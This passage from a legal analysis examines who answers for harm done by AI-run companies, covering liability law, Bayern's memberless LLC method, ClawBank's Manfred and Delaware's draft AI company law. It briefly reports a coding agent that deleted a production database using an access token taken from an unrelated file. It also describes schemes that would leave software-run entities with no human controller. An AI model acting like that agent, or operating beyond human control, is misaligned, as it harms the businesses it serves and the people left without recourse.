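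In countries that verify directors, the main constraint would be finding people willing to lend their names. A UK company needs at least one human director, and software cannot invent one who would honestly pass the identity check. Demand for nominees would rise, and their fees might too. Since the UK register links each verified person to all of their companies, heavy use of one nominee should at least be visible. A bank that sees the same woman listed as director of 400 companies has good reason to ask who instructs her. She may truthfully answer that she gets her instructions by email and has never met the sender, and she would have no way of knowing whether the sender was human.

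## Whether the identified person can be made to answer

An injured person may recover nothing even when a record names the right human. The person named, the person in control and the person liable can be three different people, as they are at Harbour Lamps LLC. The registered agent's records name a freelance assistant as the communications contact, but the assistant has no control over the company and doesn't owe its debts. The owner can switch off the shop's AI agent at any time, but isn't named in Delaware's public records and isn't normally liable for the company's debts. A friend who guaranteed the storeroom's rent owes it if the company doesn't pay, but has no say in the business and isn't listed on any register.

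The accountability argument's fourth premise requires that a court be able to make someone answer. A court can do this only if that person is liable and has something to lose that the court can reach.

### A $2 million fire and a company with $5,000

Suppose the shop's agent writes incorrect wiring instructions for a ceiling lamp. A restaurant in California follows them, which causes a fire and a loss of $2 million. The restaurant knows exactly who owns Harbour Lamps, but the shop has $5,000 in the bank and no insurance.

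The claim against the company is the easiest to win. American law generally makes a seller liable for dangerously wrong instructions, and the shop published these as its own. A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the court rejected the defence that users could check for themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's business. But a judgment against Harbour Lamps is worth at most $5,000, or a quarter of a cent for each dollar lost, and the lawyers would cost more than that.

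Under section 18-303 of the Delaware Code, an LLC's debts are its own, "whether arising in contract, tort or otherwise". (A tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessness that injures someone.) No member or manager owes them just because they hold that role. The owner loses the $5,000 but keeps the house, the savings and the profits the shop paid out in better years. The restaurant could recover money the owner took out of the shop after the fire to keep it from creditors, but generally not money the owner took out while the shop could pay its debts.

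A common defence of limited liability is that, without it, people who invested in many companies would have to watch each one closely. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) summarises this and several related arguments. They are good reasons to protect the shareholders of a listed company, but weaker ones for protecting the sole owner of a shop, who could have read its instructions.

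If the owner pays a manager to look after the shop, the same section protects the manager too. But the word "solely" limits the protection, so managers and owners remain liable for their own wrongs. If a customer had emailed the manager about a smoking lamp and the manager had done nothing, the restaurant could sue the manager for carelessness. It could also sue the owner for letting software write electrical instructions that no electrician checked, though courts are more cautious about holding people liable for merely failing to supervise. If only the agent read the customer's email, no human knew of the danger. The restaurant would then have to argue that it was careless to leave nobody reading the emails, which is plausible but harder to prove than an ignored warning.

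The developer of the AI model is probably the only defendant with $2 million. The restaurant has no contract with it, but could claim that the model was defective or that the developer was negligent. In February 2026 a California court grouped together twelve product liability cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). These cases could set precedents, though they concern psychological harm rather than fires. The article also notes that often nobody knows in enough detail for traditional defect analysis why a generative system made a particular choice. The developer would also argue that the shop should never have relied on a general-purpose model for electrical safety.

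California law, however, generally lets the restaurant collect all of its economic losses from any defendant who is even slightly at fault. A developer that was 10% at fault might have to pay the whole $2 million, because Harbour Lamps cannot pay the rest.

### The defence that California abolished

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from claiming as a defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316).

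The bill's immediate effect was small. Air Canada had tried a similar argument in *Moffatt*, but *AB 316* (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025) acknowledged that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with it. Supporters wanted to rule the argument out before any defendant succeeded. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

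AB 316 does not create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. In a negligence claim, the restaurant must still prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the fire, that such harm was foreseeable, and how much the restaurant lost. Defendants can contest each of these points and can blame one another. The bill's two opponents, both business groups, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, and an amendment in September 2025 expressly preserved the other defences.

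Under AB 316, a defendant may not argue that the AI acted on its own, but may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where AB 316 does not apply, in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at a university. The company maintains that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, thinks jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. The restaurant should have little trouble showing that the agent's mistake was foreseeable, since language models are widely known to make mistakes. It would have much more trouble if the agent had done something that no such system had done before.

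### Piercing the veil

If the restaurant cannot prove that the owner was careless, it can ask a judge to pierce the veil and make the owner pay the company's debt. A creditor typically sues the members after winning a judgment against the LLC and failing to collect it, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026).

The tests vary by state, but most require the claimant to show both that the owner did not treat the company as separate, for instance because the owner paid household bills from its account, and that respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. An unpaid judgment is not usually enough, since most failed companies leave unpaid debts. Courts also consider whether the company had too little money for the risks of its business, which lawyers call undercapitalisation. English courts are much stricter, and since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) have pierced the veil only when someone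 uses a company to evade an existing obligation, an exception that would not help the restaurant.

The US Supreme Court has called piercing the corporate veil a "rare exception". eMinutes contrasts this with studies in which claimants won 30% to 40% of the cases that raised the issue. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen took a random sample of 198 American decisions from 2006 to 2014, with these results.

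| Type of case | Decisions | Veil pierced |
|---|---|---|
| All | 198 | 35.4% |
| Contract claims | 104 | 31.7% |
| Tort claims | 32 | 15.6% |
| Claims under a statute | 55 | 49.1% |
| Company with one individual owner | 82 | 45.1% |
| Claim by an individual | 89 | 21.3% |
| Claim by a company | 91 | 46.2% |

The tort figure represents only five successes, but a larger sample going back to 1986 also shows tort claimants doing worse than contract claimants, by 21% to 31%. The opposite would seem fairer, because a supplier can demand a personal guarantee before giving credit, while a stranger whose building burns down had no chance to bargain. The restaurant could sue in both contract and tort because it bought the lamp from the shop, but if the fire spread, its neighbour could sue only in tort.

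Judges pierced the corporate veil in 33 of the 40 cases where they found undercapitalisation. That figure probably exaggerates how much undercapitalisation would help a claim against a company with $5,000, because a judge who has decided to pierce the veil has every reason to mention the facts that support doing so.

Published decisions are also a poor guide to what happens in most lawsuits. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, note that as few as 3% of federal trial judges' decisions come with a reasoned opinion that researchers can easily find, so they followed 690 federal lawsuits from the complaint onwards. Only about 10% of veil-piercing motions succeeded on the merits, or 20% counting cases that the defendant did not contest. Yet they count claimants as having got some value from the piercing claim in nearly 78% of the lawsuits, mostly because the parties settled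 while the claim was still pending. That count is generous, since nobody outside a settlement knows what the money was for. Still, the risk of losing a house gives an owner a reason to settle, which the success rates do not measure.

Running the shop with software could make piercing harder. If the software never mixes the owner's money with the company's and files every record on time, much of the usual evidence for piercing won't exist. Some legislatures have also barred the use of sloppy paperwork as evidence against an LLC's members. Under the D.C. Code's *Liability of members and managers*, for example, an LLC's failure to observe formalities is not a ground for making its members pay. The restaurant would have to argue mainly about the $5,000.

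### When officers commit a crime

Limited liability does not protect anyone from prosecution, but most serious offences require a guilty state of mind, and a prosecutor normally has to prove that the individual officer had it. In 2023 a jury in Los Angeles convicted two executives at an appliance importer for failing to report promptly to the safety regulator that the company's dehumidifiers could catch fire. The manager who ignored the email about the smoking lamp might face a similar charge, but if only software processed the email, no human knowingly withheld anything.

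A few laws do not require proof that the person knew about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. He had delegated sanitation to others, but he had the authority to correct the problem. This rule would work well for companies run by software, because a director could not avoid liability by delegating to a machine. But it applies mainly to offences concerning food, drugs and public welfare, and an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

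The main US hacking law, by contrast, requires intent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in the article, warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable under current law.

### Money set aside in advance

Insurance would help the restaurant more than any of these routes. A $2 million policy could cover the whole loss, however poor the owner was, and a sensible insurer would ask beforehand who checks the wiring instructions. But American states generally don't require online shops to carry liability insurance, as they do drivers, and a policy may exclude harm caused by AI or by deliberate acts. Some losses may be too large to insure. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*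 (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Legislatures can instead make founders put in a minimum amount of capital. Delaware has no such rule for ordinary LLCs, but its draft law on companies managed by AI includes one. A German GmbH needs €25,000, which would cover less than 2% of the restaurant's loss. The company may also spend its capital on stock, so the money might be gone before the fire.

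### Poor, abroad or powerless

Suppose the restaurant wins a judgment against the owner personally, but the owner has $3,000 and rents a room. The restaurant is hardly better off, and in the United States bankruptcy usually wipes out a debt for mere carelessness. Someone who wanted to avoid responsibility could deliberately choose such a person as the owner. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes a proposal by the researchers Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre that every company have an identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to be that human.

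An owner abroad may have plenty of money, but an American judgment has no automatic force in another country. The restaurant would have to ask a court there to enforce it and pay for a second set of lawyers. Prosecutors need extradition, which many countries refuse for their own citizens.

The owner may also be rich and local but unable to understand the software or switch it off before it does harm. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the storage volume that held the company's production database. Brinsa recounts that the agent used an access token from an unrelated file.

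Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that tying each AI action to a human is necessary but not enough. An agent may make many decisions that no human reviews, and fining the owner changes little if the owner could not have prevented them. Negligence law has the same difficulty. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether it is adequate when reasonable care cannot remove the risk. A claimant can reply that it was careless to start an agent that nobody could control. That argument is convincing against someone who gave an experimental system access to a hospital's records, but less so against a lamp shop that uses the same product as millions of others.

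Strict liability would avoid the problem. According to Stanciuc, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This would be much better for the restaurant than AB 316, because the restaurant would no longer have to show what the developer should have done differently.

### What a court can do without collecting damages

Once a claimant knows whom to sue, a court can act against that person even if they cannot pay damages. It can freeze their assets, dissolve their company or order them to stop what they are doing, often before deciding who was at fault. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked after his former girlfriend accused him of using it to harass her. The order came the week after she sued (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked,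 Judge Says*, 2026). If the restaurant had discovered the faulty instructions before the fire, an order to take them down would have helped it more than any judgment afterwards.

This reply is strong when the defendant is a company like OpenAI, which is easy to find and can lock an account. Such companies are sued often. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight lawsuits by state attorneys general in a single day. The reply is weaker when an owner has lost control of an agent, because courts do not normally punish people for failing to do the impossible.

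Freezing assets has limits too. An English court can freeze a defendant's assets worldwide before trial if there is a real risk that they will disappear. American federal courts generally cannot do this when the claim is only for money, though state law often lets a claimant seize particular property. A bank will obey a freezing order, but bitcoin will stay out of reach if only the software has the key.

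Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to cancel the certificate of an LLC that abuses its powers, but this ends only the company, not the program. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki's example of software with copies in three jurisdictions, each running its own company. Closing one company and seizing the assets of another would not affect the third. A court might more effectively order the cloud provider to shut the software down, since the provider can do that even when the owner cannot. But the claimant would first have to find out where the software runs, and neither Delaware's certificate nor the bank's identification form requires that information.

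## Companies run by software under existing law

So far Harbour Lamps has always had an owner, even if that owner was poor, abroad or unable to control the software. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that an American LLC can exist without an owner. His *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) answers critics who think the courts would never allow this. If Bayern is right, the shop's owner could resign and leave behind a company that still owned lamps, signed contracts and went to court, with software making all its decisions. Even a careful search by a bank or registry would find no human behind the company.

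### The zero-member LLC

Bayern's method has four steps.

1. A human founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The LLC, not the software, is the legal person. The LLC's operating agreement makes the software's output count as the company's decision, much as a loan agreement can let a published interest rate determine what the borrower owes. Bayern considers this a close substitute for legal personality, since the software gains the practical power to buy, own and sue. The software need not be intelligent. A simple program that brokers cloud storage would be enough, provided a court could verify its output. The company would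 lose every lawsuit by default if the software had no way to hire a lawyer, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

The method works only if an LLC can have a single member, its agreement can hand decisions to software, and the company continues after its last member leaves. Nobody now disputes that one member is enough, although lawyers once regarded one-owner companies as a loophole. The law professor Lauren Scholz has suggested that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that the founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary.

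The choice of an LLC matters because, as Rhee (2025) points out in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, American law requires human managers only for corporations. Software still cannot officially manage an LLC, but Bayern avoids this problem by giving the software no official position.

### After the last member leaves

Most of the dispute is about the founder's resignation, and the state statutes differ on what follows from it.

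- **The uniform LLC act**, which many states have adopted in some form, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members.
- **New York** dissolves an LLC "at any time there are no members", but then lists situations in which the company continues.
- **Virginia** lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last one.
- **Delaware** dissolves an LLC that has lost its last member unless a new one joins within 90 days, or within another period set by the operating agreement.

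Bayern argues that the uniform act's 90-day period is only a default, which an operating agreement can change. The act lists the rules that members may not alter, and this one is not on the list. The drafters' official comment also describes most of the dissolution rules as defaults. A founder could therefore replace the 90 days with a much longer period.

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, bases part of his argument on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company without members is no longer an LLC. The uniform act also refers to companies managed by members or managers, which seems to imply that a company has one or the other. Scherer also takes New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as a hint that managers are meant to be human.

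Bayern has good answers to the narrower points. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the section on dissolution expressly provides for companies that temporarily have no members. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so the label does not prove that members exist. As for the pronouns, New York has for decades let companies manage other companies. Bayern adds that the drafters of the uniform act deliberately allowed "shelf" LLCs, which a lawyer forms without members and keeps until a client wants one.

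These answers show that an LLC can lack members for a while, but they are weaker evidence that it can lack them forever. A shelf company is meant to have an owner eventually, as Bayern concedes, and the Delaware exception covers a gap between one member and the next. An agreement that gave Harbour Lamps 1,000 years to find a new member would fit the exception's wording, but a judge could reasonably doubt that the legislature meant to allow it. Delaware law also defines an LLC as having one or more members.

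Scherer's broader objection is that courts would find the result absurd. Bayern replies that a court would face the question only in a specific dispute. In his example, an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out about the robot eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. They might want the company dissolved, but Bayern asks how they have been wronged. Giving the seller both the house and the money would hardly be fair.

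That is a strong argument against undoing the sale, but a court could let the sale stand, dissolve the company, and appoint a receiver to sell the house and pay the creditors. The restaurant that lost $2 million in the fire would also be a more sympathetic petitioner than the neighbours. It would have an unpaid judgment and an obvious reason to want a human in charge of whatever the company owned.

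Bayern also notes that a dissolved company still exists while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years, and that the person winding them up need not be a member. But winding up means collecting what the company is owed, paying its debts and closing it down. Software that was still ordering lamps five years later would give a judge an easy reason to intervene. No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software, so both sides are predicting what judges would do.

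### Members who cannot interfere

Bayern proposes other methods in case a court insists that an LLC have members. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then resigns from both. This leaves each company with a member but no human members. Delaware corporation law bars a company from voting shares it holds in itself through another company it controls. The typical LLC statute has no such rule, and the scheme would work even if neither LLC ever voted.

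Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty of them have promised in advance to vote no, which is enough to block any change. Four friends who wanted the software left alone could get much the same result by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. Keeping a single founder as the only member would be less reliable, because by default the founder could rewrite the agreement and take the money.

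These arrangements seem harder to challenge than a company with no members, because the statutes already allow unusual voting rules. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC, but usually only when a member asks, and judges seldom agree. Bayern also mentions the cruder method of naming a member who does not exist. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider might never discover the lie.

The law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal affairs, and other states normally respect that law. Bayern therefore thinks that if one state allowed companies run by software, they could operate throughout the United States. Companies formed in other countries would not work as well. A UK company, for example, must have at least one human director, whatever its articles provide.

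### Signatures the company would still need

Even if Bayern is right about the LLC statutes, an ownerless Harbour Lamps would have trouble with the tax authorities and banks. It could not truthfully name the human "responsible party" that the IRS requires. Federal tax rules also classify an LLC by whether it has one owner or several, and have no category for a company with none.

A bank would ask the two cross-owned LLCs to name at least one human with significant responsibility for controlling them, and they would have no one to name. The 1,000 strangers would each own too little to count as beneficial owners, so the bank would again need to find someone in control. A careful bank should refuse to open an account in either case.

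However, the founder could open the account before resigning. American banks no longer have to recheck a company's owners each time it opens a new account, so the founder's name might stay on file for years. The company could also do without a bank and hold only bitcoin. The need for a human signature is therefore a serious obstacle to starting an ownerless company but a much smaller one to keeping it going.

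### Would states compete to allow it?

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. LoPucki defines an "algorithmic entity" as a legal entity with no human controller, and argues that software can lawfully control most kinds of entity in most countries, not just American LLCs. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, because software can't be imprisoned and doesn't fear capture. A company would give the software a name to trade under while hiding that it was software.

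LoPucki doubts that governments could stop software from running companies, because states compete to charter companies. A state earns fees from every company formed there. If it banned companies run by software, their founders could form them in another state, and existing companies could move. Supporters of this competition think it produces laws that suit investors. The law professor Roberta Romano called it the "genius of American corporate law". LoPucki replies that these laws also affect other people, because they determine who can control a company and what the police can learn about it. LoPucki expects a race to "no meaningful regulation at all" when companies can choose their regulator.

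The email experiments by Findley and colleagues count against LoPucki's strong prediction. Tax havens earn part of their income by selling companies, yet their formation agents were stricter than those in rich countries. The UK now verifies the identities of company directors, even though founders who dislike this can easily form a company elsewhere. The American changes to ownership reporting don't fit LoPucki's account well either. The federal government ended the reports, and Delaware, which sells more charters than most states, joined the lawsuit to bring them back.

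Congress could also avoid competition among states by requiring every American company to have a human controller. The Corporate Transparency Act imposed duties on companies regardless of which state they came from. Some trial judges held it unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025. However, Congress lacks a reason to act soon, since nobody has yet shown that companies run by software are doing harm.

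LoPucki's point about detection is harder to answer, because a ban would work only if somebody could tell which companies had no human controller, and a paid nominee would make such a company look like any other. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also think prohibition would fail, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that software should have a recognised legal form so that injured people have an entity to sue. Bills in Delaware and Argentina would create such a form.

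### Manfred's paperwork

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, an American project that sells financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio and said nobody had directly instructed Manfred to form it.

Most of the coverage relies on CoinDesk's report of a statement by ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, which Griffin (2026) reproduces in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*. Conder said that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation". Aineko is an LLC, not a corporation, so it did not need a human director, but it did need several other things from humans, or at least from legal persons.

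| Step | What ClawBank or the press reported | Who the law requires | Who it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| State filing | Registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio | A person to sign and an agent in the state to receive lawsuits | Accounts conflict; one names Conder |
| Tax number | Online application, with the number issued in seconds | A human responsible party | Not named, but there must have been one if the form was truthful |
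| Bank account | An account with federal deposit insurance | A human in control, and a human to certify the owners' details | Not named |
| Crypto wallet | A wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies | Nobody | Nobody needed |

The three accounts contradict one another about whether a human signed the state filing or had to, and none of them shows the document. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) says that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) says that American law lets an agent form a company if a human co-signs the first filing. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says that Conder signed as "legal guarantor", but ends by saying that no human signature was required.

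Conder is the most likely signer, but "guarantor" is probably the wrong word for him. A guarantor promises to pay somebody else's debts, and signing an LLC's founding document involves no such promise. If Aineko broke a contract or injured somebody, its limited liability would normally protect Conder, as it protects the owner of Harbour Lamps, although Rentier Digital says he would have to answer for it. He could still be liable if he gave a separate guarantee or was at fault himself.

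The tax number is better evidence that a human was involved. According to BlockEden.xyz, either ClawBank named Conder or somebody else as the responsible party, in which case Manfred is not officially in control, or the form was inaccurate. The speed of the reply suggests the first. The IRS issues numbers immediately only through its online system, where applicants enter the responsible party's own taxpayer number. Manfred has no such number, so the agent probably entered a human's.

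The bank account also required a human. The bank's customer would be Aineko, and the bank had to identify a person who controlled Aineko. BlockEden.xyz notes that Manfred has no passport or driving licence. The deposit insurance protects the money if the bank fails, and does not mean that anyone has approved Manfred as a customer. The reports do not name the bank or the human. According to the cryptocurrency site Zipp, ClawBank uses outside providers to open accounts and handle compliance, so one of them may have identified Conder or a colleague before Manfred applied.

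BlockEden.xyz is also wrong that Aineko would have to report its beneficial owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, because domestic companies had been exempt for more than a year.

Setting up the wallet is the only step that software could have completed alone. A program can generate its own keys, and Claw Times describes the wallet as self-custodial, meaning no outside firm holds its keys. To exchange the coins for dollars, Manfred would again need a bank account with a human on its records.

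"Autonomously" may still be a fair description of how the forms were completed, since software can fill in all of them and Manfred may well have chosen the order. It is much harder to establish whether the idea was Manfred's own, because that would require a log of the agent's instructions, and the reports cite none. ClawBank also had a reason to make the claim, since it announced at the same time that other agents could use its service to form companies.

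Claw Times goes further and wrongly says that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself". Only a person can be a member of an LLC, so Aineko has either a human or corporate member or no member at all, and nothing in the reports suggests that Conder tried Bayern's method. BlockEden.xyz's comparison of Aineko to a one-owner LLC operated by a robot is more plausible. Manfred is therefore good evidence that software can handle the paperwork, but it does not test whether a company can exist without an owner.

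Later in 2026 two of ClawBank's incorporated agents arranged a contract between their companies for a logo. Unchained reports that the agents negotiated the scope, price and deadline and signed electronically. Conder said this was not a scripted demonstration, but that he had given them the goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something. The two companies were the parties to the contract, and the agents' role resembles that of the software that ordered Harbour Lamps' stock.

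### The step Meow leaves to a human

Meow, a financial technology company in San Francisco, offers much the same service as ClawBank but is clearer about the human's role. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* describes its banking service, which began in April 2026. Meow added company formation in May. The Miami Herald wrote that banks had always wanted a human to sign, and that this barrier had just been removed.

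According to Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, an AI agent can complete every step of opening an account except the identity check, which Meow deliberately reserves for a human. The agent signs up with a business email address and sends the company's beneficial owner a link to Plaid, a firm that verifies identities. The owner enters a social security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie, and the AI model never receives these details. Only after Plaid confirms the owner's identity does Meow give the agent a key to the account, which by default lets it see the account and request payments.

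The other steps can all happen in a chat window. *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford 2026), a walkthrough on Meow's website, describes forming a Delaware LLC, opening an account, issuing a company card and sending an invoice in a single conversation. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* recommends the service to people who want a new company for every project and to foreign founders in other time zones. To form a company, these founders only have to answer an agent's questions and take a selfie.

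Meow's check makes it likely that a real human is behind each account, but it does not ensure that this person supervises the agent. The Next Web explains that a cautious firm can require human approval for any significant payment, while a busy online shop can set higher limits and require fewer approvals. An owner might take one selfie and never look at the account again. If the agent then ordered 9,000 lamps, the bank would know whom to call, but the owner might not know about the order until then.

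Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent, is the nearest real equivalent to Harbour Lamps. Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents run businesses, set it up. A physical shop needs a tenant for the premises, an employer for any staff and a holder for its California sales-tax permit. The agent cannot legally fill any of these roles, even if it chooses the stock and interviews the staff, so Andon Labs or another person must fill them. If the agent orders too much stock, the supplier can bill the tenant.

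### Groups that named nobody

Unlike Aineko and Harbour Lamps, many decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, have not registered as companies. In a typical DAO, people who hold its digital tokens vote on proposals, and code on a blockchain carries out the results. American courts have mostly held that DAOs can be sued, although some founders hoped that having no company, office or directors would make this impossible.

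The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. The group ran a trading service it had taken over from the company bZeroX. According to *The CFTC’s Alternative Service on Ooki DAO Violates Procedural Due Process*, the regulator alleged that Ooki offered trades that were legal only on a registered exchange, and that it had no programme for identifying its customers.

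The CFTC first had to deliver the lawsuit to somebody. *Declaration of Brittne Snyder* (Snyder, 2022), a CFTC paralegal's statement to the court, describes the usual method of looking up a company's registered agent on a state website. An unregistered DAO has no such agent, so the CFTC put the papers in the help-chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Critics argued that this violated the token holders' right to due process. Judge William Orrick told the CFTC to also serve at least one identifiable token holder if it could, and it served bZeroX's two founders.

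Judge Orrick held that Ooki was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose, and that the CFTC could sue it under its own name. Nobody appeared to defend it, so in June 2023 he entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty and ordered the website to close. The founders had already settled for $250,000. They were the easiest people to reach because they had once run an ordinary company.

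Private claimants have sued the members directly. After a thief took about $55 million from the bZx service, a federal judge in San Diego allowed customers to sue some of its token holders as alleged partners. In American law, people who run a business together for profit are partners even if they never meant to be, and each can owe all of the business's debts.

A similar case concerned Lido DAO, which pools cryptocurrency so that the owners can earn rewards. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's tokens and sued the DAO and several of its investors. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Samuels had alleged enough to treat Lido as a general partnership. He let the claims proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, as alleged partners, but dismissed those against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not show that it had taken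 a comparable part in running Lido. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the firms owed Samuels money.

People who avoid forming a company can therefore face more liability than if they had formed one. This helps claimants when some members are rich investment firms. It would not help against a memberless LLC, which has limited liability and no partners to pursue. It also might not help against software that one person started and abandoned, because a partnership needs at least two people.

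Some legislatures have offered DAOs a safer legal form. Under Wyoming's 2021 law, a DAO can register as a special kind of LLC. It must have at least one member, include its status in its name and keep a registered agent in the state. It must also give the state a public identifier for the code that helps manage it, and that code must be changeable. The organisation dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year.

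Wyoming's law is a poor fit for Bayern's method because it requires a member, but the member can be another company, and the public filing need not name the member. The Marshall Islands' 2022 DAO law is stricter. A DAO there must have a local registered agent and identify anyone with about a quarter or more of the voting rights. A group can stay below that threshold by spreading its votes widely enough, much as five equal owners of an ordinary company can avoid the ownership tests elsewhere.

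## Proposals for companies managed by AI, and laws against AI personhood

Bayern looked for gaps in statutes whose drafters had never considered software. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina drafted bills that would let software run a company openly. Legislators in several other American states have tried to prevent AI from ever becoming a legal person.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

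The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company". Its manager would be an AI agent that makes decisions "without routine human supervision or intervention". These companies could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. A committee chaired by the secretary of state would choose the participants. Each trial could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

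The draft departs from the Restatement's view that software cannot be an agent. It makes the manager "an agent of the AIC" and counts an AI agent as a "person" when that word refers to the manager. This personhood is narrow, because the company, not the software, would own the property, make the contracts and face the lawsuits.

Every AIC would have exactly one member, which could not be a human while the sandbox is the only way to create an AIC. Only an entity organised under Delaware law may apply to the sandbox, and the applicant has to become the member. The lamp shop's owner would therefore have to own the AIC through a Delaware company, such as Harbour Lamps LLC. The draft's definition of a member does include humans, and *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the member as "a person or an entity".

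The draft does require humans in other roles, and different people could learn their names.

| Human | Role | Who can learn the name |
|---|---|---|
| Member representative | Acts for the member and receives notice of lawsuits | The registered agent, and the secretary of state when needed |
| Point of contact | Deals with the sandbox committee | The committee and the authorities it shares records with |
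| Whoever signs the certificate for the member | Affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate | Anyone who reads the public filing |
| Owners of the member company | None | Nobody, unless the committee asks |

The most important of these is the member representative, who must be "a living human being". The representative accepts the authority of Delaware's courts but does not have to own, control or understand anything. The freelance assistant who served as the LLC's communications contact could also do this job. The draft therefore ensures that a human can receive a lawsuit without requiring a human to be in charge.

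The public certificate would name the member company, but the AIC could not add the representative's name because the certificate is limited to a short list of items. The certificate would still disclose more than an ordinary Delaware LLC does. A supplier could look up who owned the AIC, but might find only an LLC with unnamed owners.

An AIC may not own another AIC, and an AIC that loses its member dissolves. These rules would prevent Bayern's method from working on the AIC itself, but they do not cover the member company, which could have its own chain of owners. Delaware can waive only its own laws, so the federal rules on tax numbers and bank accounts would still apply, and the AIC would need a human for the forms they require.

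### What the lamp supplier would be told

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC would have to tell them its member's name and contact details, its registration number, the date the trial ends, and where to complain. It would also have to say that Delaware does not endorse the business. The lamp supplier from the earlier example, who had only an email address and a trading name, would be much better off with this information.

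In return, the supplier would accept, by going ahead with the deal, the Delaware Court of Chancery as the only place to bring a dispute about it. A small supplier in California might decide that a $3,000 invoice was not worth a lawsuit on the other side of the country.

The draft allows an AIC to test its business only with counterparties, which it defines as entities, expressly excluding individuals. Taken literally, this means the shop could sell lamps to an incorporated restaurant but not to a family. That seems to conflict with the comment in Spotlight Delaware by John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, that "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do". The draft itself makes one exception, which is that an AIC may not go into banking, though it could still have a bank account.

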